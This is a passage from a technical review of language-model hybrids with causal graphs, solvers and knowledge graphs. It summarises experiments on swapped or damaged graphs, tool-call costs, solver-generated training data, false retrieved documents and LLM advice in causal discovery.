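The method failed badly on the kinship puzzles. Errors in the graph were only part of the reason, since the model scored just 34% even with a correct graph. To find out how two people are related, it has to combine several links, such as recognizing that a mother's brother's daughter is a cousin. Most of its wrong answers from a correct graph found no relation at all. On Corr2Cause, the model mostly has to look up arrows and follow them, which it does almost perfectly. A graph is useful to a language model when the answer is easy to read off it, which is not the case for many causal questions, such as those that need a calculation.

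On StepGame, the graph worked better than the notes, but reading the story worked better than either. Hiding the story made the test harder than Corr2Cause, where the original question remained visible. Still, the result is a warning for hybrids that pass on only the graph, because they lose any information the graph leaves out.

### Graphs built by a solver

The experiment closest to a true hybrid replaced the model's graphs with correct ones. A symbolic program read the premises of 128 Corr2Cause items, ran the PC algorithm and wrote a CPDAG for each. Qwen3.5-27B then answered from that graph, with the premises still visible. Accuracy rose from 92.97% (119 correct answers) to 96.88% (124).

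All five extra correct answers came from the six items where the model had failed to produce a usable graph, which were scored as errors. On the other 122 items, replacing the model's graph with the solver's changed no answers. With two other seeds, the solver's graphs cut errors from 15 to 5 and from 18 to 4, again mainly by filling in missing graphs. In one of these runs, they also corrected a net five answers on items where the model had produced a usable graph.

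This overstates the solver's advantage, because a system without a solver could fall back on the ordinary one-turn prompt for the six items. That prompt is right about 94% of the time overall, though it would probably do worse on items the model had already failed once. If it answered four of the six correctly, the solver's advantage in this run would shrink to one answer.

In another respect, the experiment understates what a solver can do. The program that wrote the graphs can also check the claims, so it could have answered every item correctly by itself, whereas the language model made four errors even when given the correct graph. Corr2Cause does not really need a language model, because it uses a few fixed sentence patterns that a short program can parse. A hospital report would need one to translate the text for the solver, so the gain would depend on how often its translations were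 faithful, which this experiment does not measure.

### When the graph is wrong

The same team tested whether the model uses the graph. In 192 items, they replaced the correct CPDAG with another valid one that had the same variables but implied the opposite answer. If the model had not been using the graph, its answers would have stayed the same.

With the premises hidden, Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer to match the new graph in 173 cases (90.1%). As a control, the team kept the correct graph and changed only the order of its parts, which changed two answers. So the model responds to the content of the graph, not just to the presence of something that looks like a graph.

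With the premises visible, only 28.1% of answers followed the swapped graph, while 3.1% of answers changed in the control. The ideal rate is zero, because the premises determine the answer and the swapped graph contradicts them. The answers that did not follow the swapped graph were not necessarily correct. This analysis was post hoc and used an earlier run, so the 28.1% figure is less reliable than the 90.1%.

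The lower figure is probably the better guide to how a hybrid behaves in use, because the model normally sees the user's text as well as the module's output. That text offers some protection from a faulty module. But Corr2Cause premises contain everything needed to find the answer, which a hospital report may not. If the report omits how doctors chose who got a drug, the model has nothing to check a false arrow against, and it would probably behave more as it did with the premises hidden.

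Giving a language model a wrong causal graph can lower its accuracy more than giving it no graph. In an ablation in *NoisyCausal* (2026), a benchmark that adds distracting information to causal questions, accuracy was 80.7% with the proper causal graph, 65.3% without a graph and 60.9% with a random one. Supplying only a list of arrows also lowered the score. Similarly, Saouda and colleagues found that their model did poorly with only a graph's names and links.

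### The tool-use tax

In many hybrids, the model has to call the solver itself by writing a request in a fixed format and waiting for the reply. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance. It tested three models on school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, with a calculator as the only tool. It also used multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages, with tools for searching and reading the passages.

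The experiment adds the parts of a tool call one by one. First, the model reasons without tools. Next, it has to write in the format of a tool call but has no tool. Then it can make calls, but each returns a useless placeholder. Finally, the tools work. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. The last row is an additional test in which the tool returned the correct final answer to the whole problem.

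| Condition | Arithmetic | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Calls that return a placeholder | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| Calls that work | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| Calls that return the final answer | 82.2% | 91.7% |

On arithmetic, the format cost 3.96 points and the calling protocol 37.92, while real execution returned only 27.76. The sum is

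−3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12

so the model did 14 points worse with a calculator than without one. Qwen3-32B lost 15.6 points and Qwen3-4B lost 33.4. On multi-hop questions the gap almost vanished, at 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.5 at most.

The net loss is easier to interpret than the 37.92 figure because a placeholder has two effects. It makes the model go through the steps of a tool call, and it fails to return the result that a working tool would provide. Part of the "protocol" loss therefore comes from the missing result, and part of the gain from "real execution" comes from restoring it. Read this way, the placeholder row shows how a model performs when its module is missing. GPT-4.1-mini fell to 48.8% on problems it could mostly solve by itself, and did not simply go back to working them out.

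The last row concerns modules that the model ignores. Proving that a solver's output is correct is of little use if the model fails to report it. Even when the tool returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini got only 82.2% of the arithmetic problems right, fewer than with no tool. The two Qwen models did better with this perfect tool than without tools, but only by two to four points.

The paper's results suggest that distracting text is not the cause of the tools' poor results, although the paper presents it as the setting in which tools do worse than expected. On what appear to be the original problems, without distractors, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with the calculator. This 17.8-point gap is larger than the average gap.

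A better explanation is that the model didn't need the calculator. In 780 cases GPT-4.1-mini was right with a working tool and wrong with the placeholder, but it had solved 744 of them by plain reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call this capability overlap. A tool that does what the model can already do adds few correct answers, and calling it introduces new errors. They also trained a small program to decide whether the model should make another tool call before it answers. Combined with a step that checks the calculator's results, the program recovered three quarters of the loss for Qwen3-4B but only about 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

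None of these tasks is causal, so the figures should not be applied to causal solvers. School arithmetic needs a chain of calls in which one error affects every later step, whereas a causal solver might need only one call. A solver can also do things that a model cannot do reliably, such as prove that no formula for an effect exists. The models are also fairly old. In tests of Structured Thinking, forcing a tool call lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about 11 points from its baseline but made no detectable difference with GPT-5.6 Terra. The method still applies to causal hybrids, which should also be tested with the solver switched off but the calls left in place.

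If tool calls take a lot of time or money, a model should make them only when it needs to. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that six models called tools even on easy tasks. Telling Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly worked poorly on hard tasks, where it lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per saved call as on easy ones. But before a model wrote anything, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activations whether it would fail without a tool. Steering the models with this prediction cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Training may cause some of the overuse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages needless calls, and that a more balanced reward removed more than 60% of them without lowering accuracy.

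### Using the solver to train the model

A developer can also use the solver or simulator beforehand to produce training questions with known answers, so that the finished model makes no tool calls. As with CLadder, however, the model may learn only the benchmark's patterns. In 2023, Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model, on Corr2Cause. It reached an F1 of 94.7, but this fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims.

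Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, built a training set called CauGym. They generated random causal graphs with ten variables, gave each variable a simple rule for how its causes affect it, and drew samples to estimate the probabilities. They used the causal inference library DoWhy to find the variables to adjust for, and templates to turn the results into questions and worked solutions. The questions cover seven quantities, including average treatment effects and several counterfactual quantities.

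The team briefly trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on worked solutions, then compared five ways to continue training it. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training favours those that score above average. It used only 3,500 questions. The table shows accuracy on an older benchmark, CaLM, overall and for three of the seven quantities.

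| Model | All seven | Average effect | Effect on one group | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 55.4% | 84.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 14B model, untrained | 27.2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 1.4% |
| after the short first round | 51.0% | 63.4% | 15.6% | 78.8% |
| after more worked solutions | 70.2% | 85.2% | 47.0% | 85.8% |
| after GRPO | 93.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |

The trained model's 38-point lead over o3 is probably inflated, because CauGym copies CaLM's method of making questions, so the model could learn CaLM's conventions. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, for example that a patient who took a drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. Ordinary data usually narrow this probability only to a range, so a model has to learn which number the benchmark counts as correct. A short round of training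 raised the score on these questions from 1.4% to 78.8%, which looks more like learning a convention than learning to reason.

For the effect on one group, the convention even seems to be wrong. In the paper's example, a variable is high in 43.6% of cases when traffic congestion is low, and in 5.1% when it is high. The question is whether the variable would have been more likely to be high in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, so the answer is no, but the answer key subtracts the two numbers in the opposite order and gives yes. If CaLM's questions follow the same pattern, o3 may have lost many points for correct answers. The average effect is a fairer comparison, and the trained model led by 15 points on it.

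The tests with altered questions are more convincing. Deleting the sentence that named the quantity to calculate lowered the score of the model trained on more worked solutions from 70.2% to 39.5%. The average for GRPO and a similar method, PPO, fell by only 3.2 points, to 89.6%. On questions that require adjusting for a confounder, GRPO scored 86.5%, against 40.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. GRPO also scored 86.5% when two necessary facts were removed and the correct answer was that information was missing. The short first round alone gave 51.9%. Recognizing missing information covers some of what a solver does when it reports that a query is not identifiable, but without any proof that the model is right.

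*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulators instead of tables of probabilities. GPT-5 wrote each simulator as a small Python program, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running the program with a variable set from outside gives the true answer to an intervention question. Answering a counterfactual question also requires searching for hidden conditions that fit the observation, as in the CounterBench example. Qwen2.5-3B attempted questions about these programs and was trained on its own correct solutions, starting with small programs and moving to larger ones.

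Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new programs with nonsense names from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. The improvement transferred less well to programs about medicine, where accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%. On those programs, GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, reached 39.6% without this training. The simulators don't need to come from a stronger model, since Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much with simulators it had written itself as with GPT-5's.

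In these tests the model receives the whole program and has to predict its output. A hybrid could run the program instead, and for an intervention with known starting conditions it would always get the exact answer. Training a model to imitate a simulator makes little sense when a working one is already available. It makes more sense if the skill carries over to problems that have no simulator. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found some transfer to other kinds of problems. Reinforcement learning on programs with if-else conditions also improved answers about programs with loops and about mathematical word problems.

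Training answers for diagnosis can come only from a simulator, because experts may never agree on why a real system failed. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) made one hidden change in a simulator, generated the resulting data, and rewarded the model for finding the change. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.159 before training, 0.637 after learning from examples and 0.757 after reinforcement learning. The final score was higher than that of every prompted model they tested, including closed frontier models.

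## Experiments that damage or replace the external knowledge

A hybrid that queries a module for every question can fail in two opposite ways. The module's content may have no effect on the language model's answers, in which case any gain comes from something else. Or the answers may follow the module even when it is wrong. Researchers test for both failures by deliberately damaging the module and checking whether the answers change. Most have used general knowledge graphs rather than causal ones, so their results are indirect evidence about causal modules.

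### A test for ignoring and obeying

Suppose a city official asks whether clearing the drains would have prevented last week's flood, and the module supplies the fact that blocked drains caused it. A researcher can make a meaningful replacement, which changes the correct answer (for example, stating that a burst dam caused the flood), or an irrelevant one, which does not (for example, swapping one fact about the city's trams for another). Let m be the share of answers that change after meaningful replacements, and i the share that change after irrelevant ones.

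| m | i | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | ignores the module |
| high | low | follows the module's content |
| high | high | reacts to any change in its input |

Without the second measurement, a model that is only sensitive to wording would look like one that uses the facts. The CPDAG swap described earlier gave a high m and a low i when the premises were hidden, so the model was following the content.

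A hybrid is meant to follow the content its module supplies. This becomes a failure when the module is wrong and the model could have detected the error from the question or from its training. Testing whether this does net harm also requires the model's score with no module. If the score with a damaged module is lower, users would be better off without that module.

Another control scrambles the graph's facts without changing its size. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, does this by shuffling the end nodes across all the links. A system that does equally well with the shuffled graph isn't benefiting from the facts.

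### ConceptNet with every link altered

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested an older kind of hybrid, which did not put facts into a prompt. It chose among the answers to a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. A text encoder, BERT, turned the question and one answer choice into a list of numbers.
2. A program collected the ConceptNet links for the concepts mentioned in that text, and a graph encoder turned these links into a second list of numbers.
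3. A small classifier took both lists and gave the answer choice a score.
4. The system repeated this for each choice and picked the one with the highest score.

The team trained the whole system with the real ConceptNet, froze the system, and then altered the graph. They tested two graph encoders, RN and MHGRN, on two sets of commonsense questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

Four simple alterations each change a link such as (child, AtLocation, classroom) in a different way. Relation swapping exchanges its relation with that of another randomly chosen link. Relation replacement substitutes the least plausible relation available. Edge rewiring replaces "classroom" with a concept that has no link to "child". Edge deletion removes the link. When applied in full, deletion left only ten links in all of ConceptNet.

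The fifth method used reinforcement learning to train a program to search for a graph that makes no sense to people but still works for the question-answering system. The program replaced relations in the graph, choosing only among implausible ones, and received a reward when the system's predictions stayed close to the right answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after each method altered every link. In the last row, a list of zeros replaced the graph encoder's output.

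| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Links rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
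| Zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

The paper concludes that a graph can change extensively with little or no effect on performance. This fairly describes the results on OpenBookQA, where no alteration lowered performance by more than a point. The systems kept nearly all of their advantage over BERT alone when almost every link was deleted, so that advantage can't have come from the facts in ConceptNet. Even when zeros replaced the graph, RN kept 2.8 points of its 4.8-point advantage and MHGRN kept 4.4 of its 6.0. Perhaps training with a second encoder changed how the rest of the system handled the text.

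On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the gain, and deletion made both systems perform worse than the version with no graph, so these systems did use the graph's content. But the learned replacements preserved just over half of the gain, even though an automatic measure of the graph's plausibility fell from 0.94 to about 0.32. The systems had apparently learned to use relation labels as signals, regardless of what those labels mean to a person.

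Experiments that alter the knowledge graph undermine explanations drawn from it. RN and MHGRN weight the paths between concepts, and a developer can present the highest-weighted path as the reason for an answer. One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The path in the original graph linked "print" to "handwritten" by the relation "is an antonym of", and the path in the altered graph linked them by "does not desire". MHGRN answered correctly with both graphs, so the sensible path is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

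Three people rated such paths on a scale from 0 to 1, for 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset. On CommonsenseQA, the original paths scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance, and the altered ones scored 0.35 and 0.12. On OpenBookQA, the alterations lowered the score for making sense from 0.36 to 0.20 but hardly changed relevance (0.11 and 0.10). The raters agreed only slightly. They also saw one path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, which probably lowered the relevance scores. Still, the raters mostly did not find the real graph's paths useful.

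### Models that read the facts as text

Current hybrids mostly put facts in the prompt without training the model on the particular graph. The model is therefore less likely to learn to treat relation labels as arbitrary symbols, and it probably depends more on what the facts mean.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested how replacing the facts in a prompt affects language models' answers. The test used 125 factual questions about entries in Wikidata, a free online database. Each prompt contained 50 facts, of which an average of 23 lay on the path to the answer. Replacing all the others with facts from an unrelated question changed the average F1 score of four models by only 0.003, from a baseline of 0.579. Replacing all 50 facts reduced the F1 score of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.579 to 0.005 when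 the prompt told them to use only the supplied facts. When the prompt also allowed them to use their own knowledge, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.231.

So the finding on OpenBookQA does not apply to these models, whose answers clearly depended on the graph's content. But the result does not show that they answer according to false facts. An unrelated graph removes the right evidence without suggesting a particular wrong answer, so the models may just have lacked it.

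The correct answers that remained came mostly from the models' memory. With the more permissive prompt and the unrelated graph, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. A company's private graph contains facts that no model has memorised, so if that graph were faulty, a model could answer few questions about those facts correctly.

The results also differed by model. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the unrelated graph and 0.334 with no graph, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027. The no-graph runs used a different prompt, so small differences mean little, but the prompt is less likely to explain a drop as large as Haiku's.

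Irrelevant facts can make a model's explanations less reliable without making its answers less accurate. As these facts filled the prompt, the share of cited facts that matched the supplied ones fell from 91.4% to 88.8%, while answer accuracy stayed the same. Canedo therefore recommends scoring the cited evidence separately from the answer.

### Which missing facts matter

Most knowledge graphs have gaps, and the effect of a gap depends on where it is. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small graph, and then removed up to 30% of the links in four ways: at random, around the things named in the question, from the most common link types, or touching the answer or one step away from it. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores out of 100. A minus sign means the score improved.

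| System | Full graph | Random loss | Loss near the question | Loss by type | Loss near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, facts in the prompt | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| PoG, an agent that explores the graph | 79.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| GoG, an agent that also fills gaps from memory | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
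| NSM, a trained graph model | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |

Removing links near the answer lowered scores the most for all 13 systems, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. This partly results from the test's design, since removing every link to the answer can also remove the answer's name from the prompt. The drop was largest where there were few alternative routes. For the four models that read the facts directly, it averaged 26.7 points on small graphs and 7.4 on large ones.

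Removing links near the question helped five of the systems, and NSM gained 24 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that these links can distract a system from better evidence. The comparison isn't entirely even because each method removes links only from its own list of candidates, so a question with few suitable links may lose less than 30% of its graph.

Real gaps may also come in clusters. *The Mechanism Matters* warns that a real graph could lose every link of one type, or every link to one thing, which random damage does not capture. Removal by type in *MissDiag* comes closer, and it harmed 12 of the 13 systems slightly less than random removal did.

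The most harmful gap for a causal solver may be one involving a confounder, as in the clinic example, and the graph does not show that anything is missing.

### Filling the gaps from memory or the web

GoG has the language model supply missing facts itself, but in the table it still lost 19.8 points when links near the answer were missing, compared with PoG's 11.6, and ended up with a lower score than PoG. Both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and a larger model with more knowledge might fill the gaps better.

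A system can instead search the web when its graph is incomplete. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes Graph-RFT, a system trained to decide when to search. It searched more often as the researchers made the graph less complete, and it outperformed GoG at every level of completeness. Its advantage was larger on the more complex of the two question sets.

When a graph has gaps, a model may sometimes do better without it. Cao, Van Durme and colleagues (2026), in *ARIA*, extracted 2,839 causal relations from papers on two-dimensional materials, linking a material's processing to its structure and its structure to its properties. When they simply gave the retrieved relations to DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small reasoning model, its overall score was 0.337 for predicting properties, compared with 0.340 without the graph, and 0.301 for designing a way to make a material, compared with 0.345. They call this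 problem contextual tunnelling, in which the model focuses on a true but partial fact, such as that heat improves crystallinity, and neglects the rest of the mechanism.

ARIA uses the graph only when it contains a complete chain from processing to property. Otherwise it looks for a similar material, and if that fails, the model answers from its own knowledge and warns that the answer is speculative. This approach raised the scores to 0.410 and 0.454.

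But these are overall ratings by another language model, and the separate rating for scientific accuracy fell from 0.252 to 0.235 for prediction and from 0.265 to 0.205 for design. On the design tasks, the system never found a complete chain and found a usable analogy for only 20% of the queries, so it presumably answered about four in five without the graph. The better choice of evidence therefore can't explain much of the improvement on those tasks. Something else in the set-up, such as the format of the answers, may have raised the ratings.

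### Falling back to the original text

Graphs that a language model extracts from documents contain errors as well as gaps. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, checked such graphs by hand and found the same types of error whichever model had built them. In one type, the graph contradicts the source, for example by recording that a drug is associated with a higher risk of stroke when the report found no association. Other types include replacing a specific relation with "associated with", dropping a date, and omitting the link that connects two facts.

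The team then tested five systems on graphs from builders of different quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in every case. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take more than one passage to answer.

| System | Graph by Qwen-3-1.7B | Graph by GPT-4o-mini | Graph by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 4.8 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| HippoRAG2 | 22.8 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
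| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 | 68.0 | 70.4 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |

CS-RAG, the team's own system, lost about four points when the weakest model built the graph, while three of its rivals lost more than 30. With a good graph, CS-RAG has little or no advantage. On another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, GFM-RAG scored 76.9 and CS-RAG 71.0 when GPT-4o-mini built the graph.

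In a second experiment, the team damaged the GPT-4o-mini graphs by altering each link with a probability between 10% and 50%. They tested false links and missing information separately. The competing systems' scores fell as the damage increased, and fell faster when it was concentrated around the things named in the question. CS-RAG's scores barely changed, even at 50%. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini by itself, so it is unclear which of the damaged systems performed worse than the model would have without a graph.

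CS-RAG gets this stability by deciding at each step whether to trust the graph. It splits the question into steps, finds candidate links for each, and turns their relevance scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. It then computes the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σp²

Three equally probable candidates give N = 3, while three with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give N = 1/0.66, or about 1.5. When N is at or below a threshold (2.0 for HotpotQA), the system continues through the graph. Otherwise, it searches the original documents for that step.

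A low N shows that one candidate stands out, but that candidate can still be false. A false link with no competitors gets N = 1 and passes automatically. GPT-4o-mini judged that the evidence supported at least one candidate in 82% to 95% of the steps that passed.

The fallback helps. Removing the check and the document search lowered the F1 score on HotpotQA from 69.8 to 64.7 with GPT-4o-mini's graph and from 68.0 to 60.2 with Qwen-3-14B's. The fallback also takes longer when the graph is bad. Answering took 6.4 seconds with the weakest builder's graph, compared with 4.1 seconds with GPT-4o-mini's.

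However, CS-RAG is robust to bad graphs largely because it stops using them. With the weakest graph builder, only 15.6% of the steps on HotpotQA went through the graph. Even with a decent graph, a stricter threshold that cut the graph's share of steps from 61.5% to 20.4% raised the F1 score from 69.8 to 72.1. The same happened on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, but not on 2WikiMultihopQA. The paper doesn't test a version that makes the same plan but uses the documents for every step, and such a version might do just as well.

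### False documents

The documents in that experiment were intact, so they could correct a damaged graph. Falling back to the documents doesn't help if they contain false statements. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on documents containing factual errors, given either as plain text or as a graph that Microsoft's GraphRAG had built from them. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

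| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 93 | 96 |
| False documents as text | 9 | 71 |
| Graph, with nearly the same prompt | 1 | 11 |
| Graph, with GraphRAG's own prompt | 7 | 8 |
| Graph, told to use only the documents | 3 | 0 |
| Graph, told to combine them with its own knowledge | 24 | 35 |

Every version of the graph left the models far below their scores with no documents. GPT-4o-mini also scored much lower with the graph (11%) than with the text it came from (71%), under nearly the same instructions. This may be because extraction turns a passage into bare assertions and removes details that would have made an error look suspicious, but nobody has tested this. The 0% is less surprising, because the instructions were to answer only from the documents, which were false.

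With accurate documents, the graph could help GPT-3.5 answer questions that combine facts from several documents, raising its score from 55% to between 82% and 87%, depending on the prompt. The graph's structure helps a model connect true statements, but it also seems to make the model more likely to accept false ones.

The proposed remedy is a prompt that has the model weigh the documents against what it already knows. This gave the best accuracy of any graph version, but GPT-4o-mini still reached only 35%, about half its accuracy with the plain text. With the same prompt, it reported errors in 100% of the cases and supposedly corrected 86% of those it detected. These figures are hard to reconcile with 35% accuracy, unless the two measurements used different criteria for a correct answer. The detection rate also comes only from documents that contained errors, so a model that always reported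 an error would score 100% too. The test needs accurate documents to measure false alarms.

### Declining to answer

Amamou and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when all the documents are irrelevant. The prompt restricting the model to the documents produced the most refusals, but GPT-4o-mini still declined only 43% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 33%. With GraphRAG's own prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined 13% of the time. The restrictive prompt also produced the 0% accuracy with false documents, so it can't deal with both problems.

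Newer models more closely follow instructions to use only the supplied facts, so they leave out answers they could otherwise give. When Canedo gave the six models this instruction but no facts, they scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 when they could answer from memory. That may be a good trade-off in a medical system, but a general assistant would lose many correct answers whenever its graph was unavailable, such as when the service behind it had shut down.

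The restriction can also distort a comparison if it applies to only one side. Canedo first applied it only to the runs with a graph and found that the graph hurt performance on questions needing three or four steps. When the runs without a graph had the same restriction, the graph improved performance on three-step questions, and the result on four-step questions was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding.

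### Supplied causal links against remembered ones

The false documents contained ordinary factual errors. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested causal links instead, and found models ignoring the links they were given. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether a particular event causes some other event. The supplied link related to what the model presumably believed in one of four ways.

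| The supplied link | Example | Question | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with it | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| adds to it | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| contradicts it | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand | Does heavy rain promote cactus growth? | about 50% |
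| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | high, and near 100% for GPT-5 |

The models were GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the supplied link contradicted remembered facts, even GPT-5 did little better than guessing. To answer correctly, a model has to ignore one remembered fact, that rain does not spread deserts, while still using another, that cacti grow in deserts. Yamin and colleagues report that the answers switched between following the supplied link and following the remembered facts.

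Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to an unclear question. The simpler prompt told the models to assume the link but also to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", and a model that did so could fairly answer that heavy rain is bad for cacti. In addition, a language model generated the chains of events, and if a chain has a weak step, its expected answer is doubtful. A clearer instruction to reason only within the assumed world might raise the scores.

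The CPDAG swap avoided this kind of conflict because it used lettered variables, about which the model had no prior assumptions. With real events, the model's prior assumptions can conflict with the module's output. A causal module is most valuable when it corrects a wrong assumption, but these models were least likely to use it properly in those cases.

Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-4o-mini accepted false documents while a larger model in the same family resisted false causal links. A false document often states the wrong answer outright, so the model only has to repeat it. To answer the causal questions, the model must combine the supplied link with facts learned in training. The causal prompts also presented the link as a single assumption, whereas the documents presented their errors as facts.

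The team tried to fix the problem by training GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked reasoning. Accuracy rose to about 90% for links that added new information, but rose only slightly for links that contradicted the model's beliefs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced accuracy when the link was irrelevant, which suggests the model had started using links it should have ignored.

An experiment with small models trained from scratch shows how this can happen. The models first learned an artificial knowledge graph, then practised questions such as "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" Early in this second round, they learned the shortcut of repeating whatever place the assumption mentioned. The shortcut gives the right answer to that question, but the wrong one if the assumption is instead that New York is in Canada, which is irrelevant to the Eiffel Tower.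 The extra training led the models to follow assumptions they had previously ignored, and they never became good at recognising irrelevant ones, although a third of the practice questions contained one.

Including the same kind of question in the original training worked much better, with accuracy approaching 100% even on the hardest type. The models learned faster when a special marker identified the questions that contained an assumption. A hybrid could label each fact as verified, uncertain or hypothetical. The right response to "heavy rain causes deserts to expand" depends on whether the user is posing a thought experiment or the database has an error. So far, the evidence for such markers comes only from these small models trained on artificial facts.

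## Trials of hybrids that analyse data

The modules discussed so far supply facts or graphs that existed before the user asked a question. Other hybrids start from a table of measurements and must find the causal graph, the size of an effect, or both. In these hybrids, the language model either guides a causal discovery algorithm or runs the analysis software.

### Where advice can enter

Discovery algorithms differ in how they use the data. PC tests which variables are independent. GES searches for the graph with the best score, often the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

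score = log P(data | graph) − (k/2) × log N

k is the number of parameters in the graph, and N is the number of cases. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises extra arrows. NOTEARS gives every possible arrow a numerical weight, adjusts all the weights together, and then removes the arrows with small weights.

All three make mistakes when data are scarce, and PC and GES also leave some lines without arrowheads because several graphs fit the data equally well. A language model could help with both problems by using what the variables mean. The table shows five ways to use its advice, with the hospital's data as the example.

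| Role of the advice | What the model does | What can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | proposes age → drug, and the search begins there | the score, if the search runs long enough |
| Hard constraint | forbids drug → age | nothing |
| Soft prior | adds points to graphs that contain age → drug | strong enough evidence in the data |
| Tie-breaking | orients a line that the data leave open | nothing |
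| Later repair | edits the finished graph | nothing, unless a program scores the edited graph |

### The case against model advice

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should never determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, either directly or through a prior. They would let it guide the search for a graph, as long as the choice between graphs depends only on the data.

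The first argument is that language models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph makes each variable depend only on its direct causes. This seems to me a weak objection to advice from a language model, because the order in which a model produces words doesn't limit what the words can state.

The second argument is better. With unlimited data and no hidden confounders, PC and GES find the correct family of equivalent graphs, and unreliable advice from the language model can void that guarantee. Wu and colleagues object in particular to adding a bonus to a score such as BIC for arrows the model suggests. Because only the fit term grows with the number of cases, the bonus may dominate in a small study and become negligible in a large one.

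But a prior should behave this way. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a graph given the data is the log probability of the data given the graph, plus the log of the graph's prior probability, plus a constant. A bonus is therefore legitimate if it expresses a real prior probability, and enough data will outweigh it unless it gives some graphs zero probability. The objection does apply to bonuses whose size is chosen arbitrarily. It also applies to methods that subtract a "prior" term from an independence test's statistic, because the result no longer follows the distribution the test relies on.

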